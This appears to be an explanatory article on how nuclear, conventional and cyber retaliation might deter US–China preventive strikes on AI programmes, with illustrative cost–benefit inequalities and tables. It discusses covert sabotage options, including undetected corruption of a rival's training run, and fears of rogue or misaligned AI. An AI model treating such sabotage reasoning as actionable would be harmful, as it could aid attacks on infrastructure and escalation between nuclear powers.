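# How Nuclear, Conventional and Cyber Retaliation May Deter Preventive Strikes on AI Programmes

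## Preventive attacks on AI programmes and the idea of deterrence

A preventive attack on an AI programme is an attack by one state on another's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, meant to stop a threat that the attacker expects to grow. The programme includes everything the effort depends on, in the public or private sector: data centres, chips, power supply, models and the people who build them. Writers on the subject worry most about the United States and China, which lead the field and both have nuclear weapons. They also worry particularly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some expect superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks, to follow soon after.

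Suppose that intelligence officials in Washington or Beijing tell their government that the rival is months away from AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this moment as a distinct phase of the competition. The officials may be wrong, because progress in AI is hard to measure from outside. The government can attack now, while the rival's lead is small, and risk war with a nuclear power, or wait and risk finding in a year or two that it can no longer resist the rival at all. CNAS wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene against China, even though the US lead in frontier models would seem to make China the likelier attacker.

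Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects to gain or lose from it. Because deterrence depends on beliefs, a government's mistaken idea of what AGI can do may matter as much as what AGI can actually do.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first, while a preventive attacker faces no imminent attack but fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, deliberately defines preventive attack loosely in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He includes cyberattacks and similar means as well as armed force, and excludes only the tools of normal peaceful competition. By this definition, a state that secretly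 sabotages a rival's models has carried out a preventive attack, even if no war follows.

Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers, though not all, extend the exception to an attack that is about to happen. They cite a standard that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in 1841, after British forces had destroyed the steamer *Caroline*. Under it, the need to act must be instant and overwhelming, and leave no time to deliberate. A country that trains a powerful model on its own soil has attacked nobody, and its rivals still have time for diplomacy. A rule that allowed force against dangers years away would let almost any state attack a rising neighbour.

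Writers on AI often say "pre-emptive" where lawyers would say "preventive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, for instance, describes states that would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" AI projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival, although an AI project is not an imminent attack. Pre-emption and prevention are closest when a state believes that a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear forces. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, warns that such a state may feel an "imperative to strike first".

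### Targets and means

An attacker could target many parts of an AI programme. Mueller lists laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power generation and transmission, and the plants that make products incorporating AI. An attacker could also target the models, or physically harm or intimidate people, from researchers to investors. The means include long-range missiles, cyberattacks, assassination, coercive threats, and psychological and information warfare. Sabotage can range from an open explosion to interference so subtle that the victim may blame an accident. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programmes.

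Deterrence depends less on the choice of target than on how destructive and outrageous the attack is and how easily the victim can attribute it, meaning establish who did it with enough confidence to justify a response. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, because few states have the weapons to do it and American sensors would track the weapons. By contrast, a software fault or a fire at a substation might leave the victim guessing for months.

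The two countries also present different targets. The American effort is spread across many private firms that duplicate much of each other's work, whereas Mueller describes China's as more centrally controlled. Both depend on foreign supply chains, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Private ownership may not spare a company from attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research suggesting that Chinese military researchers, in interpreting Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

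AI facilities can be attacked in wars that have other causes. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 was part of a wider conflict with the United States. In a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector simply to weaken it.

### Why a state might strike, and why it might wait

The motive writers discuss most is fear of losing power. On this view, the first state to build AGI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Mueller sorts the capabilities that enthusiasts expect into irresistible offensive power, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. Patell and Guest call such capabilities speculative, but add that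 a government that believed in them and feared a rival would use them to destroy its state might risk nuclear war to prevent that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which the United States took such a risk.

A second fear is that a rival's AI could undermine a country's nuclear deterrent. If it could find the country's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, the country would lose its protection against every other threat. James Fearon, the political scientist who wrote the RAND volume's chapter on nuclear weapons, doubts that AGI could do either reliably. A government that disagreed with him would have reason to act while its deterrent still worked.

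The remaining fear is that a careless programme might lose control of its AI and cause damage beyond its own country's borders. This gives even a state that trusts its rival's intentions a reason to interfere. Governments may not give this reason much weight, however. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lead them to underestimate the danger of rogue AI and make them less inclined to start a war over it.

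The country leading in AI may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

However, the laggard may not much mind coming second. Mueller gives the example of a China that acts as a "fast follower", letting the Americans do the expensive pioneering, spying on the results, and expecting to put the technology to better use than its inventors. An attack would be counterproductive for such a China because it would damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. China's present priorities give the example some support, since CNAS finds that AGI does not guide the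 Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. The United States could also be the follower, and CNAS advises it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Quickly copying a rival's advances makes sense only while the follower can still catch up. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement. A small lead could then become very large before a copy was ready. Rendall and colleagues think a strike would be especially likely if such an explosion were plainly under way in the rival's systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. China could use that time just as well to copy the leading systems as to attack them.

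A hesitant government may also wait because it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that its rival is on course to get one, or that the rival would use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest also note that it may expect any American advantage to be temporary. They find that authors disagree enormously about how likely preventive conflict is, with Burdette and his co-authors near the low end.

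### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller groups ways to discourage a preventive attack under three headings: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. These correspond roughly to denial, punishment and positive inducements in older deterrence theory.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept incoming weapons, or hide its facilities, harden them, or spread them out so that it can rebuild what it loses. It must put most of these defences in place before any attack, which takes money and slows its AI progress, and an attacker can still target whatever remains exposed. Denial may also fail to deter attacks that require few resources and carry little risk, as some cyberattacks do, because even a tiny chance of success may make them worth trying. Mueller also counts destroying the would-be attacker's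 weapons before it can use them as denial, but between the United States and China this more aggressive option could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Deterrence by punishment leaves the target exposed but threatens the attacker with retaliation. In September 2026, Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of China's state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond on American soil, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. He said such a warning was meant to prevent the strike. Hu holds no office, so his words do not commit Beijing. The mildest form of punishment is retaliation in kind, an attack on the attacker's own AI programme. Mueller doubts that this would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme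 to destroy its rival's stronger one.

Positive inducements make the alternative to attacking more bearable. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which entered a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought peace would be worse. The United States and China could develop some AI jointly, open their programmes to inspection, or even leave facilities vulnerable on purpose so that each had leverage over the other. Patell and Guest examine American promises not to use powerful AI against other states' survival, and find two problems. The gains from breaking the promise would grow with American power, and a later president might have different aims. They think such promises could still help if the adversary is unsure of the danger to begin with, as it probably would be.

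These approaches conflict, since a state cannot both shield its data centres completely and leave them exposed as a pledge of good behaviour. Deterrence between Washington and Beijing probably has to rely mostly on the threat of punishment, because full protection is out of reach, trust is scarce, and both governments already maintain large forces for other purposes. An invading army can suffer ruinous losses on the battlefield, but an attack by missile, malware or a few agents puts few of the attacker's people at risk, so the harm that deters it has to come later and fall on the attacking state.

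### Second strikes, credibility and thresholds

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive an enemy's first strike and still destroy the enemy's cities. When both sides have it, neither can disarm the other, and each expects devastating retaliation for a large nuclear attack. Strategists call the resulting restraint mutual assured destruction, which *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, dates to the late 1950s. An attack on data centres would leave the victim's missiles and submarines in place. The attacker would therefore know that the victim could destroy it, but would have to judge whether the victim would do so.

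Strategists call a threat credible if the other side believes that the state making it would carry it out. This is harder to believe when carrying it out would be ruinous for both sides. Mueller explains that with nuclear weapons the scale of the harm offsets some of the doubt, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Threats of lesser punishment must be more believable to deter. A government can make its threat more credible by announcing a red line that it would be embarrassed to abandon, but an exact line also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that American strategy has a significant gap here. It recommends a detailed and largely classified policy on how to respond to attacks on AI infrastructure, along with a deliberately less specific public statement.

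A retaliation threshold is how severe an attack must be before others expect the victim to respond with a given kind of force. A state may have a low threshold for cyber retaliation, a higher one for conventional strikes and a very high one for nuclear weapons. Mueller is certain that some limited or ambiguous attacks fall below the nuclear threshold, but adds that even the victim may not know beforehand where it lies. An attacker has an obvious reason to stay below it. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, reasons that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). But small attacks may achieve little, and an attacker that wants to cripple a large programme may have to do something its victim cannot overlook.

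### The debate since 2025

The current debate took shape in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Mueller and two RAND colleagues published a critical reply the same month. Much of the later debate has been about whether such threats would stabilise the competition or make it more dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and want the United States to prioritise avoiding strategic disaster over winning the race.

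In August 2026 the CNAS report raised the possibility of American strikes on Chinese data centres, three months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had talked about AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Opinion is divided on whether either country would attack. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something outwardly harmless, but they thought a government might take the risk if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage.

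## When the fear of retaliation outweighs the gain from a strike

A government that considers attacking a rival's AI programme has to compare the danger it would remove with the harm it might suffer in return. A short inequality sets out the comparison. It is a simplification for the sake of illustration, not a formula from the literature. Let *p* be the chance that the strike works, *V* the loss that a successful strike would avert, *c* the strike's direct cost, *q* the chance that the victim retaliates, and *R* the harm that retaliation would do. The attacker gains by striking if

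*pV* > *c* + *qR*

Leaders measure *V* against the future they expect if they do nothing, so *V* may be large even for a country that is safe today. The direct cost includes weapons, diplomatic damage and anything useful the attack destroys, such as research the attacker had hoped to steal. The chance of retaliation depends on whether the victim can tell who attacked it and is willing to respond.

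Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.2, *R* is 100 and *c* is 1, in whatever units the government uses to compare losses. The right-hand side is then 21, so the strike is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds 42. If nobody could hit back, it would be worthwhile whenever *V* exceeded 2. The risk of retaliation therefore accounts for nearly all of the threshold, even though the attacker thinks retaliation is unlikely. Halving *p*, the chance that the strike works, to 0.25 raises the threshold to 84, which is the same effect as doubling the right-hand side.

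Only the product of *R* and *q* matters. A 1% chance of a response that does 10,000 units of harm counts the same as a certain response that does 100 units. A nuclear threat can therefore deter even when it is barely credible.

Leaders do not decide purely by calculating expected gains and losses. Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that they tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, which suggests that they give a small chance of disaster more weight than such a calculation would. He also thinks that major wars usually happen because clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. A government that misjudges one of the numbers may still attack when the expected losses from retaliation outweigh the gain.

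### Small strikes and large ones

An attacker chooses both whether and how to strike. It could make a small strike, such as covert sabotage of a model or a power supply, or a large one, such as a missile attack on many data centres. In this example, both cost 1 to carry out, and *R* is again 100.

| | Small strike | Large strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of retaliation (*q*) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
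| Pays if *V* exceeds | 15 | 85 |
| Pays if *V* exceeds, with *R* doubled to 200 | 25 | 168 |

When *V* is between 15 and 85, only the small strike is worth making. Above 85 both are worth making, but the attacker prefers the small one until *V* passes 120. This is because the large strike adds 0.4 to the chance of success and 48 to the expected loss, and 48 divided by 0.4 is 120. If *R* doubles, that threshold rises to 240. The comparison understates the case for the small strike, because a victim would probably respond less severely to a small attack than to a large one.

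Deterrence therefore tends to push attackers towards smaller strikes. A government that would have bombed its rival's data centres if it could do so safely may try to corrupt the rival's models instead, perhaps more than once. If the outcomes of five small strikes were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 0.67, and the probability of provoking retaliation would still be just under 0.1. Under this assumption, such a campaign is more effective and safer than the single large strike. In practice, the victim would improve its security after the first attempt and become more willing to retaliate as the attacks continued, so the outcomes would not stay independent for long.

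The table suggests that threatening worse retaliation is a poor way for the defender to deter small attacks. Doubling *R* raises the small strike's threshold only from 15 to 25. Increasing *q* from 0.02 to 0.1, by getting better at identifying attackers and more willing to respond, raises it to 55. This supports Mueller's view that the ability to attribute covert attacks is plainly worth having. He expects great-power war to remain the easiest kind to deter because the losses would be so obvious, and limited actions to be harder to deter because they seem to risk little and to be easy to hide. But he adds that a small war can grow into a big one, and he advises governments to avoid covert operations against a serious adversary unless they are prepared for exposure and escalation. An attacker that considers only the victim's immediate response will therefore underestimate *R*.

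### A government with little left to lose

Retaliation deters least when the attacker expects disaster anyway. If *V* and *R* both stand for the survival of the state, they are equal and cancel out, and *c* is too small to matter. The attacker then has reason to strike roughly when *p* is greater than *q*, meaning the strike is more likely to succeed than to bring retaliation. Threatening something worse doesn't help the victim, because the attacker already believes its survival is at stake either way.

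The rule is only rough because a state can be destroyed only once. Leaders who were certain that a rival's AI would destroy their country would have no chance of survival if they waited. Any strike that might both work and go unanswered would improve their odds, even if retaliation were much more likely than not. Leaders who are less certain have more to lose from retaliation. Suppose again that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, and that retaliation would be fatal. If the leaders think the rival's AI has a 50% chance of destroying them, striking raises their odds of survival from 50% to 60%. If they put that danger at 20%, striking lowers their odds from 80% to 72%. Striking and waiting give equal odds when the danger is one in three.

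How desperate a government feels therefore depends on how firmly it believes several uncertain things. If a government saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the rival would get one if it was, and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it to destroy other states, it would put the danger at one in eight. That is well below the break-even point in this example. As Patell and Guest suggest, reassurance from the rival would only have to keep that estimate below the level at which attacking looked worthwhile.

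Mueller uses Japan's decision for war in 1941 as his example of "strategic desperation". That summer the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil on which Japan's navy depended. Japan could regain the oil only by giving up its conquests. Otherwise, its leaders could let their reserves run down or fight a country with a much larger industrial base. In December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, hoping that early victories would persuade the United States to settle.

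The attack was a mistake if judged by comparing *p* with *q*, because an American military response was almost certain. The near-certainty of war did not deter Japan's leaders, who accepted it because they thought peace would mean slow defeat and expected the war to be limited. In terms of the inequality, they judged *V* to be very large and badly underestimated *R*.

The case also fits poorly with standard theory. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe Japan as a weak but rising state, and note that the usual models predict rising states will keep the peace so they can go on growing. Japan attacked anyway, and the prospect of long-run growth did not reassure leaders who believed another country could cut it off. By analogy, a China that was catching up in most other ways might still panic over AI if it thought a single American breakthrough would end its rise.

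Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941. But two differences make desperation less likely. The oil embargo was already harming Japan, whereas the power of AGI is still a forecast. Japan also had no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AGI would not allow anyone to conquer a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed state could lose the race and still survive. The arsenals that make both powers dangerous to attack therefore also give them less reason to be desperate, as long as both governments trust those arsenals.

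### Strikes that disarm the victim and strikes that do not

In a nuclear first strike, success itself protects the attacker. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how much a first strike must be worth before a state would launch it:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

*I* is the cost of acting, *D* is the destruction from nuclear war, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it. The attacker gains *V* with probability π and suffers *D* with probability 1 − π, so it breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0. Solving for *V* gives the threshold. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the threshold is about 12 when π is 0.9, 102 when it is 0.5, and 10,000 when it is 0.01. The threshold rises steeply as π falls, which is why a second-strike capability deters a disarming attack so strongly.

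Tan's formula is a special case of the earlier inequality in which *q* equals 1 − *p*, so the attacker suffers retaliation only if the strike fails. This assumption does not hold for an attack on data centres, because even a perfect one leaves the victim's missiles and submarines intact. Suppose that the attacker is 90% sure of destroying its targets but thinks there is a 50% chance that the victim will retaliate. The gain from the strike then has to exceed 57, compared with 12 if success also disarmed the victim. Getting better at hitting data centres does not by itself protect the attacker from retaliation, and success might even make retaliation more likely, since the victim would have lost more. If *q* also rose to 0.9, the threshold would be 101.

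The broken link between an attack's success and the risk of retaliation also makes some attacks that will probably fail more attractive. A disarming nuclear strike with a one-in-ten chance of success would be nearly suicidal, and worthwhile only if *V* exceeded 910. A covert cyberattack with the same chance of success, but only a 2% chance of provoking retaliation, is worthwhile once *V* exceeds 30. Analogies with nuclear first strikes therefore make a highly effective bombardment of data centres look safer than it is, and an act of sabotage with little chance of success look more dangerous than it is.

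Tan contrasts the nuclear formula with a model of when a country would deploy its own AGI. The model assumes that a badly controlled AGI would ruin both countries, whichever built it. A country that waits is as exposed to that ruin as one that deploys, so the harm from a catastrophe counts equally against both choices and cancels out. Making the catastrophe larger therefore does not slow the race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

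The two countries in this model can only deploy or wait. If one of them could also attack, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out, because stopping the rival would avert the expected harm from the rival's accident. A government that feared an accident more would then see a larger *V* and have more reason to strike, but this added reason would disappear if it went on to build an equally dangerous system itself. Tan also assumes that the country that comes second is left with almost nothing. That belief is the one most likely to make a government ignore the threat of retaliation, and Fearon's argument about nuclear arsenals shows that it is far from settled.

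### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

Because a strike and the retaliation for it would destroy things that both countries value, two governments that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree on it without fighting. In his much-cited 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon asked why states fight anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies two of his answers to a race to superintelligence. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that they have reason to hide or exaggerate, and the second is that they cannot always make a believable promise to keep a bargain.

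AI worsens the problem of hidden strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The two sides may therefore disagree about who is ahead. One might also enter a crisis unaware that its rival had already broken into its systems. Each could then expect to do well in a fight. Better information would help, but a state cannot reveal a hidden weapon or a route into its rival's networks without giving the rival a chance to counter it.

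Even if both sides knew everything, they would still struggle to make believable promises. Fearon argues that this difficulty, rather than unequal growth as such, causes preventive war between rational states. Suppose that two countries dispute something worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it now, and that war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer to split the prize 55 to 45. But one country will soon have AGI, which will raise its chance of winning to 90%. The weaker country could then expect nothing from a war, because its 10% chance of winning 100 would only just cover its costs. The stronger country may sincerely promise to hand over 45 next year, but nothing will force it to keep that promise when the time comes. The weaker country foresees this and fights now for its expected 40, although both would have been better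 off with the promised split.

Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks, where striking first brings an advantage, and in bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced chips and access to leading models are similar, because whoever gets more of them today will bargain from a stronger position tomorrow. Conceding some of them to a country that is falling behind could reassure it by shrinking the shift in power it fears, but the leader would give up part of the advantage it is racing for.

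The threat of retaliation works by making war worse than a bad peace, although it does not make anyone's promises more believable. If the damage from war in the example were 60 for each side instead of 10, the weaker country would expect a net loss of 10 from fighting now and would do better to accept nothing. But this holds only if the stronger country cannot later take much more than the prize now in dispute. If leaders think that AGI would put their state's survival at risk, the damage from war has to be far greater to deter them.

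Stronger promises are hard to devise because the gain from breaking them grows with the stronger country's power. Patell and Guest point out that a financial penalty that seems large now could look trivial after AI had multiplied the economy. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest therefore consider steps, which they call foreclosure guarantees, that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals even if it later wanted to. The most effective versions depend on technology that does not yet exist. However, a promise might need to last only until the adversary expected to catch up.

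Formal models of the whole race mostly give pessimistic results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Only the growing danger of misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to others could create conditions for cooperation.

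This last result seems to contradict Tan's model, in which shared danger restrains nobody. Timing explains some of the difference. Tan's model starts with the race already under way, whereas Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice that countries face before it begins. They find that restraint can last if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the benefit of being first. If both results are right, the two governments have a better chance of a deal before either believes that the other is close to AGI. All these models take the benefit of being first as given, so they can show what a government would do if it believed that AGI would be decisive, but not whether any government believes this.

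### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash try to judge the likelihood in their RAND working paper of May 2025, which has a later edition entitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four key variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies
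- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable conflict with the rival appears.

These correspond closely to the terms of the inequality. The expected shift in power and the apparent inevitability of conflict determine *V*, because a rival's growth threatens a state only if the rival is likely to exploit it. Effectiveness is *p*, and the costs include *c* and the expected harm from retaliation. In the passages that Import AI quotes, Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline. The odds rise if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rise further if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

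Burdette and Demelash then use three scenarios to examine how such pressures might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later edition reaches the same two conclusions. These are judgements based on theory and scenarios, since no country has yet had AGI, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. *V* is large only if most of the conditions that would raise it hold at the same time, and *R* is always potentially enormous between nuclear powers.

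The second finding is more surprising, because most discussion is about an attack by the country that is falling behind. The inequality suggests some possible reasons. A government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, whereas one trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. AGI might also help its owner find weak points in the rival's programme or defend itself against retaliation. With *q* at 0.2, *R* at 100 and *c* at 1, as in the first example, a monopolist with an 80% chance of success would strike if *V* exceeded 26, while a laggard with a 25% chance would need a *V* above 84. But the monopolist would usually be defending an advantage rather than its existence, so its *V* might also be smaller. If the finding is right and the United States gets AGI first, whether China can deter an American attack may matter more than whether the United States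 can deter a Chinese one.

Because the risk of a preventive strike depends so much on what leaders believe, talk about AGI can affect it. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Keeping policymakers ignorant of how powerful AI may become seems wrong, yet convincing them may make preventive attacks more likely. Mueller advises a country that is leading the race not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential to an insecure rival. He concedes that the American government has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

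RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract published in Spanish and English, suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and nearness are unclear. In the inequality, doubt lowers *V* for leaders who average over the possibilities, but not for those who focus on the worst case. Leaders in the second group may also fear that by the time the doubt is gone it will be too late to act.

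## Nuclear retaliation and the threshold below which it is not believed

Mueller, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, bases the case for nuclear deterrence on two points. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, and even a small chance of nuclear war weighs heavily with leaders. Neither country could cripple the other's AI sector by force without doing damage on the scale of a war. The American sector is so large and varied that wrecking it with missiles and bombs would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks". Mueller thinks much the same is true of China, despite its smaller arsenal.

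The inequality from the previous section shows how small a chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose that the attacker would suffer a loss of 10,000 in a nuclear war, that the rival's AI threatens it with a loss of 1,000, and that a campaign of strikes has an even chance of averting that loss. The expected gain from the strikes is 500, so leaving aside their direct cost, a 5% chance of a nuclear reply is enough to cancel it. If the attacker thinks the rival's AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, the expected gain rises to 5,000 and the chance has to reach 50%.

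The argument weakens as the attack gets smaller, because a nuclear reply becomes harder to believe. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, expressed a similar doubt about his own country's threats. He said that using large-scale nuclear options in a regional conflict could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute, but that political leaders would more plausibly refuse to use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

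### A crisis as an auction in risk

Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches. The bigger, stronger and more skilful side could throw the other even if it cared less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons turned these conflicts into auctions. A country losing on the battlefield can still raise the stakes because it can destroy the winner's cities. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, later, by using a few nuclear weapons. A side might put bombers on alert, move mobile missiles out of their garrisons, or attack targets close to the enemy's nuclear forces. The side willing to run the greater risk gets its way, unless nuclear war breaks out first.

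A simple calculation, which is not Fearon's own, shows why interests matter so much in such a contest. Let *v* be what a government gains if the other side backs down, *D* the harm from nuclear war, and *r* the risk of that war. Standing firm brings *v* with probability 1 − *r* and costs *D* with probability *r*, so it beats backing down as long as

*r* < *v* / (*v* + *D*)

With *D* at 10,000, a government that values the stake at 1,000 will accept a risk of up to 9%. One that values it at 2,500 will accept up to 20%, and will win the auction. The number of warheads matters only through its effect on *D*, which is already enormous for any country whose cities the other side can reach. Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it, because Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power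 than any other government cares about removing him.

In a crisis over data centres, the victim would probably have more at stake at first, since the attack would hit its own territory and perhaps kill its own citizens. But an attacker that expected its rival's AI to destroy it would set *v* at 10,000 and accept a risk of 50%. The two governments may also misread each other. Leaders who regard talk of superintelligence as salesmanship might not understand how frightened their rival is, and might keep raising the risk, believing that it was about to back down.

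The victim's potential gain from nuclear retaliation also depends on whether the attack is still going on. Retaliation cannot restore what a single, finished raid destroyed, so the victim would be running the risk mainly to discourage another. During a campaign lasting weeks, the victim could still save much of its programme by forcing the attacker to stop, so it should be willing to accept more danger. An attacker therefore has reason to finish quickly, which is hard against a large and scattered sector.

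### Four attacks of rising severity

The table applies the same reasoning to four possible attacks. The gains are invented, and the cost of nuclear war is again 10,000.

| Attack | Attacker's expected gain | Chance of a nuclear reply that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected corruption of a training run | 10 | 0.1% |
| Blackout at one site | 2 | 0.02% |
| Missiles on one remote data centre | 20 | 0.2% |
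| Campaign against the whole sector | 500 | 5% |

A small attack gains little, so even a minute chance of nuclear war would make it not worth launching. But the attacker may believe that a small attack carries no such risk.

An attacker who secretly corrupts a training run can treat the chance of nuclear retaliation as zero. The attacker could alter the data or code so that the model turns out worse than its developers had hoped, and they blame their own methods. A government cannot retaliate for sabotage it does not know about. Even if investigators found the cause a year later, they would have only a weak model and disputed evidence, and nobody would have died.

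A blackout at one site is visible, but its cause may be unclear, and engineers can usually restore power. No government would plausibly start a nuclear war over an idle data centre. The risk of nuclear retaliation would be greater if the attack spread through the grid and left a large city without heating or working hospitals in winter. An attacker that is confident of staying below the threshold is therefore assuming it can control the damage.

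A missile strike on a remote data centre might kill few people, but it is an open armed attack on the victim's homeland, and the victim would almost certainly know who launched it. A conventional response is much more likely than a nuclear one. The nuclear risk is no longer zero, however, because the first exchange might lead to others, and because the victim may not know, while the missiles are in flight, whether they carry nuclear warheads or what they are aimed at. Missiles heading for eastern Xinjiang, for example, could be aimed at its new data centres or at its large field of missile silos. Whether leaders would treat a risk of one in 500 differently from no risk depends as much on their temperament as on calculation.

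A campaign against the whole sector would hit dozens of data centres, power stations and chip plants, probably killing many people. To reach these targets, the attacker might first have to destroy radars, air defences and command posts, some of which may also protect the victim's nuclear forces. The victim could then reasonably fear that a disarming strike was next. A 5% chance of nuclear retaliation seems credible in this case, and an attacker might well expect a higher one.

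### What the United States, China and Russia have declared

Governments publish policies on when they would consider using nuclear weapons. These policies are not binding in a crisis, but they are the public evidence a rival would start from. None of the policies described here singles out AI data centres, so whether they cover data centres depends on broader terms such as "infrastructure".

The United States leaves room for a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that deterring nuclear attack is "not the sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons. It limits their use to "extreme circumstances", but these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, notes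 that the previous review, in 2010, also referred to extreme circumstances but interpreted them very differently. When the 2018 review came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine interpreted it as covering a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid.

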